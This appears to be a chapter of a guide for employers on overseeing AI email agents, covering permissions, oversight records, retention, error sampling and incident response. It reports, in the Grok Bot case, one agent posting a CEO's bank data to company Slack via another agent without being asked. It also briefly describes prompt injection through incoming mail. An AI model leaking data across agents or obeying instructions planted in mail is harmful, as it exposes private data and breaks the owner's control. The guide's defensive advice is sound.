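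The alternative is to give the agent a separate account with narrower permissions. SpaceXSI's *Team Bots* (2026) describes shared agents that each have their own handle in Slack, so colleagues can see when they are addressing one. An agent's connections to other applications can belong to individual users or to the whole team. A team-wide connection could let a junior employee ask about files she can't open herself, so it should give access only to what every user of the agent is allowed to see.

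An agent with its own account can still write in Dana's name. Microsoft's email system has two permissions for this. With *send as*, the message appears to come from Dana alone. With *send on behalf of*, the sender line also names the account that sent it, for example "Northfield AI Agent on behalf of Dana Reed".

| Arrangement | What the recipient sees | What the log typically shows |
|---|---|---|
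| The agent uses Dana's password | Dana Reed | Dana's account |
| The agent has delegated access to her account | Dana Reed | Dana's account, often with the name of the connected software |
| The agent has its own account and "send as" permission | Dana Reed | The agent's account, sending as Dana |
| The agent has its own account and "send on behalf of" permission | Northfield AI Agent on behalf of Dana Reed | The agent's account, sending on Dana's behalf |
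| The agent has its own account and address | Northfield AI Agent | The agent's account |

Giving the agent Dana's password is the worst choice, because the log won't show which of them acted and she can lock the agent out only by changing her password.

It makes sense for Dana to use her own account to send the drafts she has read, and for the agent to send the rest on her behalf. Some email programs show only Dana's name on messages sent on her behalf, so those messages still need their AI notice at the top.

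A separate account takes more work to administer, and it is hardly safer if the administrator copies Dana's permissions to it. But it lets the employer suspend the agent without locking Dana out.

### When agents share information

Separate permissions can also fail if agents pass information to each other. Shane Mac, chief executive of XMTP Labs, had two agents on Grok Bot, a service from SpaceXAI. One, "Personal CFO", had read-only access to his bank accounts, and the other, "Chief of Staff", was connected to his company's Slack.

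Ancell's *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (October 2026) reported that Mac's bank balances and spending had appeared in the company's Slack. According to Heute's *KI postet Finanzen von CEO in Firmen-Slack*, the post went out under his name, and other executives could read it for about two hours. Mac found out from an employee.

The finance agent had no access to Slack, but Heute reports that it could communicate with the agent that had access. Ancell adds that the agents shared one cloud computer. This cooperation is part of the product's appeal. The launch announcement, quoted in *Grok Bot* (Tsai, 2026), describes people running several agents in parallel under a "chief of staff".

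Mac's explanations are hard to reconcile. He wrote that nobody had asked for the post, but according to Mint, he also wrote that the agent had handled "an ambiguous instruction badly" and confused chat groups with similar names. The Grok Bot team told him it had fixed the problem.

Read-only access to the bank would normally stop an agent from moving money, but disclosing the balances only required reading them. Together, the two agents could do something that neither could do alone. A group of connected agents that can read five sources and post in four places has 20 possible routes for a leak, and reviewing each agent's permissions separately will miss some of them.

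An employer should therefore treat agents that share a computer, a memory or a message channel as a single agent. If it wouldn't let one agent both read personnel files and write to customers, it shouldn't let an agent that reads those files pass messages to Dana's agent.

### Instructions in incoming mail

Dana's agent reads whatever strangers send her, which exposes it to prompt injection. A model receives its instructions and the mail as text and can't reliably tell them apart. In 2024, researchers reported a weakness of this kind in Slack's AI tool, and Slack's owner, Salesforce, patched it, according to TechRadar's *Slack AI could be tricked into leaking login details and more*. Filters and better models stop some attempts, but an employer shouldn't rely on them alone.

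An agent is most dangerous when it can read mail from outsiders, open confidential files and send information out. Removing any one of these abilities greatly reduces the possible harm. For example, an agent that sorts mail from strangers doesn't need access to contracts, and an agent that works with contracts can be limited to drafting, without permission to send.

Limiting recipients and attachments helps here too, as does denying the agent access to account settings and forwarding rules. Approval helps if Dana can see the original email and the full list of recipients. An attacker may still fool the agent, but can do less damage with these limits in place.

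### Other companies' platforms

An employee's permission may not be enough when the agent uses another company's website. The main US case concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. Its assistant can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Amazon sued in November 2025, after telling Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the store. In March 2026 a federal judge in California provisionally barred the assistant from the store, finding strong evidence that it had the customers' permission but not Amazon's.

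The federal appeals court for the western states overturned that order on 4 August. Judge Smith (2026) explains in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* that the federal computer-hacking statute applies to whoever "accesses" a computer without authorisation. The court considered the assistant a tool, so the user was the one accessing Amazon. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots from the user's browser and send back instructions, but never contact Amazon's servers directly. Amazon's claim under California's computer-crime law failed for the same reason. The court left its ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

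The ruling protects the vendor more than the user. The court decided who was accessing Amazon's computers, but not whether a customer may use an agent that Amazon has refused to allow. If the user is the one accessing the site, a platform might direct its next complaint at an employer whose staff use such agents. The ruling also concerned a browser on the user's machine, so it may not cover agents that run on a vendor's computers, as Muse does.

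Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, points out that platforms can still set rules through their terms of service. In September Amazon blocked Muse and told customers who tried to use it that an unauthorised agent violates conditions "to which our customers have agreed". According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Amazon also objected that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can't see passwords. Amazon has its own AI agents, which gives it a commercial reason to exclude rivals, but that doesn't necessarily weaken its contractual argument.

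On 1 December the trial judge dismissed part of Amazon's amended complaint but allowed its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026).

TechRadar's *Bank of America tells customers to stop sharing banking passwords* reports that the bank has asked customers not to give AI agents their usernames and passwords, and that some customers have lost access to their accounts after agents made payments.

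Before an agent logs in to a bank, marketplace or customer portal, the employer should check the site's terms and use its official connection for software if it has one. For most employers, losing an account is probably a greater risk than a lawsuit. If Dana's agent breaks a customer's rules by submitting quotations through its purchasing portal, the customer could suspend Northfield's account in the middle of a tender.

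### Agents that staff connect themselves

An employer can't set permissions for an agent it doesn't know about. AI that staff use without approval is called *shadow AI*. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) discusses one example, an incident that Community Bank, a regional bank in Pennsylvania, detected on 5 May 2026. The bank already offered an approved tool, but according to American Banker's *A bank breaks its silence on its shadow AI breach*, an employee used a personal account on another tool and uploaded bank data to it from a personal device.

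The bank's policies prohibited emailing the file or copying it to a device, but the employee signed in properly and uploaded it instead. An agent with access to a whole mailbox could expose much more than one file. A listed US company may also have to disclose such an incident publicly within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors.

Restrictions on an approved tool can lead staff to look for workarounds. TechRadar's *I leaked secrets* describes a company whose official connection kept an AI assistant out of its internal documents. An employee, who may only have wanted to finish a task, got around this by setting up another connection. The account comes from NordLayer, a security vendor.

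Administrators of Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace can require approval before staff connect outside software to their work accounts. They can also see and remove software that staff have already connected, and Barndoor.ai's survey suggests they may find a lot of it.

These controls may miss an AI browser, because it works inside a session the employee has already opened. If it works like Comet, it may also send screenshots of company pages to its vendor. The employer therefore has to control which browsers and extensions can access its systems, and whether staff can sign in from personal devices.

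Community Bank's experience shows that offering an approved tool isn't always enough. The bank did not say why the employee preferred another one. Employers should ask staff what they use and what the approved tool can't do, and make clear that they won't punish honest answers. They should also decide quickly on requests for other tools, because an employee who has to wait six weeks for permission to use a scheduling agent may connect one herself in two minutes.

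## Documenting the oversight

Dana's employer may have sensible permissions and a careful approval step, but a regulator or judge can only assess them from evidence, so an employer with poor records could fail to show that its oversight is good. In 2023, Uber failed to convince the Amsterdam court with its account of its human review, partly because it had not explained what its reviewers knew.

For any message or decision, an outsider should be able to establish:

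- who was responsible for it;
- what the system had permission to do at the time;
- what the reviewer saw;
- what she did;
- why she did it.

The *oversight record* is the set of documents and logs used to answer these questions. It is easiest to keep in three layers. A standing file describes the arrangement and changes a few times a year. A record of each action shows what happened to one message. A periodic report shows how well the review works across hundreds of messages.

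### The standing file

The file starts with a register that lists each agent's owner, purpose, vendor, model version, accounts and permissions. CDF Labor Law (2026) advises California employers to list every system that scores, ranks, flags, schedules or evaluates workers, whether they built it or license it. This includes tools that nobody in the company calls an agent, such as shift-planning software.

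Next comes the level of review for each action, with the reasons for choosing it. An entry for Dana's agent might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Action | States a price to an existing customer |
| Level | 3, approval before sending |
| Reason | The price can bind the company, and nobody can take it back once the customer accepts |
| Estimate | Review saves about €24 per message and costs €2 |
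| Reviewer | Dana Reed, or Sam Ortiz when she is away |
| Decided by | Sales director, 1 February 2027 |
| Next check | 1 August 2027, or earlier if the model changes |

The file should also show what training the reviewer had, what she may refuse or change, and how much time she gets. Some commenters on California's draft privacy regulations wanted them to require that reviewers have enough time and resources. The California Privacy Protection Agency answers in *FSOR Appendix B* that the duty to analyse a system's output already includes "devoting the necessary time and resources". It adds that a business cannot "self-certify" out of the rules, so a policy that humans review every decision won't help an employer whose reviewers had 18 seconds for each.

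The last part is the employee's agreement to let the system act in her name, with the date of any change or withdrawal.

The employer needs to keep old versions of the system's permissions and limits. If a customer disputes a March quotation in November, the employer has to show which ones applied in March. FINRA's *3110. Supervision* already requires brokerage firms to keep the names of their supervisors with the dates each one served, and to keep earlier versions of any procedures they publish electronically.

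### The record of each action

When someone reviews a message, the record should contain the agent's draft, the final text, the sources on the reviewer's screen, her name, the times, her edits, her decision and her reason. Software can fill in everything except the reason, because an automatic entry such as "Checked and approved" is no evidence of what the reviewer thought. At 20 seconds each, writing reasons for her 32 weekly messages about prices and terms would take Dana about 11 minutes a week.

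When the agent sends a message that nobody read, the record should show that too, along with the rule that allowed it. Leaving the reviewer field empty is not enough, because an empty field could also mean that the software failed to save the name.

The employer should keep these records where neither the agent nor the reviewer can alter them, and should add corrections as new entries. It also has to save the figures the reviewer saw, because a link to the price list won't show them once someone has updated the list.

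The logs that the EU AI Act requires may not be enough to document human oversight. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to log events that help people identify risks and major modifications and monitor how the system operates. It requires logs to identify the people who verified the results only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. An agent that ranks job applicants could therefore meet Article 12 without logging who reviewed the ranking. Legal 500 suggests that UK employers check whether their logs show where and how people intervened.

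### A record for a price quotation

Here is a complete record for the customer who wanted 8% off a $50,000 order.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Northfield mail agent, model version 4.2, instructions of 1 March 2027 |
| Permission | May draft prices but not send them without approval |
| Draft | "We can offer the order for $46,000 if you sign by Friday." |
| Sources shown | The customer's email; list price of $50,000; Dana's discount limit of 5% |
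| Reviewer | Dana Reed, with her own security key |
| Time | Opened 9 March 2027, 10:02; decided 10:06 |
| Edits | $46,000 changed to $47,500 |
| Decision | Approved as edited |
| Reason | "8% is over my limit. 5% is fine for a repeat customer." |
| Sent | 10:06, the edited version, to one recipient |

Many systems would keep only "Approved, D. Reed, 9 March 2027, 10:06". That entry doesn't prove which text Dana approved, whether she could see the list price, or whether anyone changed the email afterwards. If the agent had access to her browser, the entry doesn't prove that she, rather than the agent, clicked.

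The full record also has limits. She might have taken a phone call during the four minutes between opening the email and deciding, so the times show only that she could have read it. Her edit is stronger evidence that she did, because she had to notice the discount to change it.

Research on delegation also suggests keeping the steps of a review and not just its result. Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026), in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, propose describing each task by a *delegation trace*, which they write as

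> D = ⟨s, o, r⟩

The scope, *s*, is how much of the task the person handed over and how central that part was. The oversight, *o*, is what she then inspected, revised or verified. The recovery, *r*, is whether she noticed a problem and took back control. In the quotation, Dana handed over the whole email, including the price, had the list price and her limit in front of her, and corrected the discount. Chiatti and colleagues argue that a label such as "verified" leaves out this history. They also want the three parts read together, because someone who hands over a lot and steps in promptly may oversee the system better than someone who hands over little and checks nothing.

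Their proposal came from a study of 56 people, mostly computer science students in Milan. Each participant judged seven AI answers to questions about videos, then chose how to handle a similar task in future: reject the AI's help, use it and verify the result, or delegate fully. They chose to verify in 59% of the 392 cases. Even when they reported high trust, they wanted to keep some control 79% of the time, so asking reviewers how much they trust an agent is a poor substitute for recording what they do.

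After adjusting for trust, the odds that participants would choose a higher level of delegation rose by about 22% with each further task. The results don't show whether participants were learning, getting comfortable or getting tired. The study also measured only what people intended to do, and nobody has yet tested the trace method. An employer can still use the idea with little extra work, since an approval screen can log when a reviewer opens a source, edits a draft or refuses it.

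### A record for a disciplinary decision

Decisions about people need a fuller record, because the employer may have to prove that the review took place. Suppose that, after SB 947 has taken effect, an attendance agent at Northfield's California office flags a sales representative.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and output | Attendance agent, version 2.3: "Nine unapproved absences, June to August. Recommend written warning." |
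| Data behind the output | Attendance log, 1 June to 31 August 2027 |
| Reviewer | Ruth Adler, HR manager, trained 12 May 2027, may reject any recommendation |
| Her view before seeing the recommendation | "Nine absences to explain. Talk to him first." |
| Compared with | Leave records: no approved or protected leave on the nine dates. Rota: he was due to work on all nine. |
| Employee's account | Meeting on 13 September: he confirmed the dates and said that neither sick leave nor any other protected reason applied |
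| Similar cases | Two colleagues with eight and ten such absences received warnings |
| Decision | Written warning, 14 September 2027 |
| Reason | "Leave records, rota and his own account all confirm the output. A warning matches what others got." |
| Notice | Separate written notice, delivered with the warning |

If Adler had found protected leave on one of the nine dates, as the reviewer does in a similar example from the National Law Review, Northfield could not have used the agent's output, but it could probably have started again from the leave records and the rota.

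An entry that reads only "Warning approved, R. Adler, 14 September 2027" proves that Adler, in HR, approved the warning, but not that she compared the output with anything, as the notice to the employee states she did. SB 947 can put the burden of proof on the employer, and Northfield would then have to rely on Adler's memory.

Under the text GovBuddy reproduces, the representative can also ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of his own data that the system used. An earlier version of the bill would have entitled him to a copy of the last 12 months of that data. The employer can write the description quickly if it has recorded which data the agent used. The description must not identify other people, so the row about similar cases should use case numbers rather than names.

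### The periodic report

Every month or quarter, someone should summarise the individual records in a report. The report covers the number of messages at each level of review, the samples and the errors in them, the share of seeded errors that reviewers caught, overrides, incidents, and any changes to the model, instructions, permissions or level of review.

The record should list edits and refusals separately. If Dana reviews 416 messages about prices and terms in a quarter, edits 61 and refuses nine, she has overridden the agent in 17% of cases. If that share falls to 5% the next quarter, the catch rate helps explain the drop.

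Dana shouldn't compile the report on her own reviews. FINRA's rule bars supervisors at brokerage firms from supervising their own activities or reporting to the people they supervise. A firm too small to comply must document why it can't and explain how its arrangement still works. In a small sales office, Dana and Sam could check each other's reviews, although each might be lenient.

The report should go to someone who can change the level of review or pay for more reviewers' time.

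### How long to keep the records

Retention periods differ by law and by type of record.

| Records | Minimum period | Legal text |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic logs of a high-risk AI system, where the employer controls them | Six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it | EU AI Act, Article 26(6); from 2 December 2027 for employment systems |
| Job applications, personnel records, selection criteria and automated-decision data | Four years | California Civil Rights Council regulations; in force since October 2025 |
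| Requests under California's privacy law, and the employer's answers | 24 months | California privacy regulations, section 7101 |
| Risk assessments under California's privacy law | Five years after completion, or as long as the processing continues if that is longer | California privacy regulations, section 7155 |
| A broker's business correspondence | Three years, the first two in an easily accessible place | FINRA Rule 3110 and SEC Rule 17a-4(b) |

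Article 26(6) gives way to other EU and national law, particularly on data protection. The text is in the European Commission's *Article 26*.

California has extended its record-retention period from two years to four. The California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) confirms that the rule covers automated-decision data, so it applies to the agent's output about a rejected applicant as well as the manager's notes. SB 947 sets no retention period, but the four-year rule will usually cover the same disciplinary records.

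FINRA also requires brokerage firms to keep records showing who prepared and who reviewed each outgoing message. If an AI agent wrote a message and the firm lists only the broker as its author, the record is arguably false.

Employers need a way to find the logs as well as a policy for retaining them. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy profession's main association, observes that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that the policies cover a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs. An employer can test this by asking IT to produce the complete record of one message from four months ago. If the vendor stores the logs, the contract should let the employer export them, even after cancelling the service.

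### Keeping no more than necessary

Data protection law, however, restricts the personal data these records can hold. NAVEX's *ICO report agentic AI opportunities and risks* explains that Article 5 of the UK GDPR limits personal data to what is necessary for its purpose, and that the ICO expects a specified purpose for each stage of an agent's work. The EU's GDPR contains the same limit. Both also forbid keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires.

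A record can be complete without copying everything. Adler needs to record that no approved leave covered the nine dates, but not the medical history of someone who did have leave. For the 240 weekly scheduling notes, the sent messages and the ordinary log are enough. When the retention period ends, the employer should delete the record unless a dispute is pending.

Reviewers also have a claim to privacy. A log that shows when Dana opened each message and how long she took is also a minute-by-minute record of her working day. If the employer used it to rank managers by speed or diligence, Dana might leave messages open while she does other work, and the log would no longer show how long she spent reviewing them.

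One solution is to treat the two kinds of review differently. For a decision about someone's job, the exact times stay in the record for the full retention period, because they help show that the review was real. For ordinary email, the software can delete individual times once the quarterly report is finished and keep only averages. The employer should tell reviewers what it records and promise not to use the times to set pay or targets. In the EU and the UK, Dana can ask for a copy of her data.

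### When the other side asks for the records

In a US lawsuit, each side can normally demand relevant documents from the other, including drafts, approval logs and quarterly reports. English courts also order disclosure. In most EU countries the parties can get fewer documents from each other, but a rejected applicant can use the GDPR to request the personal data the employer holds about him.

An employer that expects a lawsuit must stop deleting relevant records, even if its normal schedule calls for deleting them. Under Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can order measures to repair the damage if a party lost irreplaceable electronic information because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it. If the party meant to deprive the other side of the information, the court may tell the jury to presume that it was unfavourable to that party. Someone therefore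 has to switch off automatic deletion in both the employer's and the vendor's systems.

Good records can hurt the employer that keeps them. If a customer sues, their lawyer could use a report showing that Dana misses 40% of wrong prices as evidence against the employer. Some managers will conclude that it is safer not to measure how many errors their employees miss.

California's employment rules weaken that argument, at least for discrimination. According to Mondaq's *California's New AI and Automated Decision Rules*, whether an employer tested for bias is relevant to a claim, as are the quality and recency of the tests and the employer's response to the results. Never having tested helps the claimant. An employer that found a problem and did nothing is probably in the worst position, so the periodic report should record a response to each finding, even if that response is a reasoned decision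 to change nothing.

Reviewers should know that a court may read their notes, so they should record useful reasons, such as "8% is over my limit", and leave out jokes about the customer. A lawyer-directed investigation may be confidential, but routine review records usually aren't.

### What a sample can prove

The most useful number in the periodic report is the agent's error rate, and the employer usually has to estimate it from a sample. Suppose someone reads 300 randomly chosen routine replies and every one is correct. If 1% of all replies contained an error, the chance of finding none in 300 would be

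> 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or just under 5%. The employer can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. As a shortcut, the upper limit after a clean sample is roughly 3 divided by the number of messages.

If three of the 300 replies contain errors, the estimated error rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 2.9%.

Both calculations assume that the checker finds every error. If she finds only 60%, the sample in which she found three errors probably contains five, and the estimated error rate rises to 1% ÷ 0.6, or 1.7%. The interval widens to about 0.3% to 4.8%, not counting the uncertainty about the 60% itself. For the sample in which she found no errors, the upper limit on the error rate rises from 1% to about 1.7%.

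The employer should sample each kind of message separately. Of 300 messages drawn from Dana's whole mailbox, about 180 would be scheduling notes and only 24 would concern prices, dates or terms. Even if a reviewer found no errors in those 24, the error rate for that group could still be as high as about 12%. Software separate from the agent should pick the messages at random, because reviewers tend to pick short ones.

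Even a sample of 300 messages will usually miss an error as rare as the wrongly attached contract. Errors with a shared cause, such as an outdated price list, come in clusters. The formulas treat each message as independent, so when errors cluster, they give an interval that is too narrow.

### When to loosen or tighten review

Sample results are most useful if the employer decides beforehand how it will respond to them. Otherwise a busy manager will be tempted to stop reading the samples after any good week.

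On the earlier figures, an error in a routine reply costs 50 euros and reading one reply costs 67 cents, so reading every reply pays for itself if Dana finds an error in more than about 1.3% of them. The employer can compare the error rate she finds in a sample directly with this threshold, without adjusting for errors she misses, as long as she samples and approves replies with equal care. A weaker reviewer would find fewer errors in the sample but would also prevent fewer by reading everything.

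A possible rule for routine replies would be:

| Result or event | Response |
|---|---|
| No errors in the first 300 replies, or at most two in the first 500 | Move from approval to sending within limits, with a sample of 12 a week |
| More errors than that | Keep approval, fix the commonest cause and start a new count |
| Three or more errors in four weeks of samples | Return to approval and look for the cause |
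| One error that exposes confidential data or harms someone | Return to approval at once |
| A new model, new instructions, new tools or a new data source | Return to approval for the next 300 replies |

An agent exactly at the 1.3% limit would pass the first test less than 5% of the time, but good agents will often fail it too. If 1% of an agent's replies contain errors and Dana finds 60% of those, she has about a one in six chance of finding no errors in 300 replies, and about a 42% chance of finding no more than two in 500. Continuing to approve such an agent's replies costs only about 44 euros a week more than it saves, so the employer can afford to wait.

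The trigger for tightening should be easier to reach, since waiting for proof means sending more bad messages. If the error rate stays at 2%, Dana will find three or more errors in 48 sampled replies only about 2% of the time, or roughly one false alarm every four years. But even if the error rate jumped to 10%, the trigger would go off in a given four weeks only slightly more than half the time, so customer complaints need to count as well.

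After a model update, Dana needs a new sample of replies, because the earlier one describes a different system. Reading the next 300 replies takes her five hours over two and a half weeks. She can shorten this by first running the new version on last month's mail without sending anything, which should reveal the common faults. Vendors sometimes change a model without announcing it, so the contract should require notice, and the record of each message should include the model version. Sending the agent the same 20 test emails every week would also help the employer notice an unannounced change.

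The legal minimums still apply, however good the sample results are.

### After a wrong message

Suppose Dana's agent has promised seven customers delivery "within ten days", when the goods are six weeks away. The software should have held these messages for approval, but it looked for calendar dates and missed the phrase.

1. *Stop the agent.* Dana doesn't yet know whether the problem is limited to delivery times, so she presses the stop button rather than blocking one kind of message.

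2. *Preserve the log.* IT copies the messages, instructions, model version, permissions and stock data before anyone resets or updates the agent, and switches off automatic deletion for these records. A well-meant fix in the first ten minutes can erase the evidence of what went wrong.

3. *Correct it with the recipients.* One customer complained, but IT has to search for everyone who received a similar promise. Dana writes to all seven herself:

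> We told you in our email of 9 March that your order would arrive within ten days. That was wrong, and I am sorry. We expect to deliver it in the week of 19 April. If that is too late, please call me today and we will look for another solution.

If a customer has already accepted the promise, the correction may not release Northfield from it, so Dana should ask the company's lawyer about those orders before she writes.

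4. *Notify where the law requires it.* A wrong delivery time normally concerns only the customers. If the agent had sent one customer's personal data to another, the EU and UK versions of the GDPR would give Northfield 72 hours to tell the regulator, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk was high, it would also have to tell the people affected. For high-risk AI systems, Article 26 of the AI Act will require an employer to suspend a system that may present a risk, and to inform the vendor and the authorities. A serious incident, which can include a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, requires immediate notice. IAPP lists incident response among the common gaps in companies' evidence, and warns that a general plan for cyberattacks doesn't cover an AI system that produces harmful or unexplained output.

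5. *Find the cause.* The agent's own explanation is only a lead, so IT should repeat the task with the saved inputs. Here there are two faults: the agent guessed a delivery time without checking the stock, and the filter recognised only calendar dates. Fixing the filter alone would leave the agent guessing.

6. *Revise the level of review.* Northfield blocks the agent from mentioning delivery times unless the software inserts them from the stock system. Until that works, every reply about an unshipped order goes to Dana for approval. The sales director enters the change and the reason in the standing file, the incident goes into the next quarterly report, and the count of 300 replies starts again from zero.
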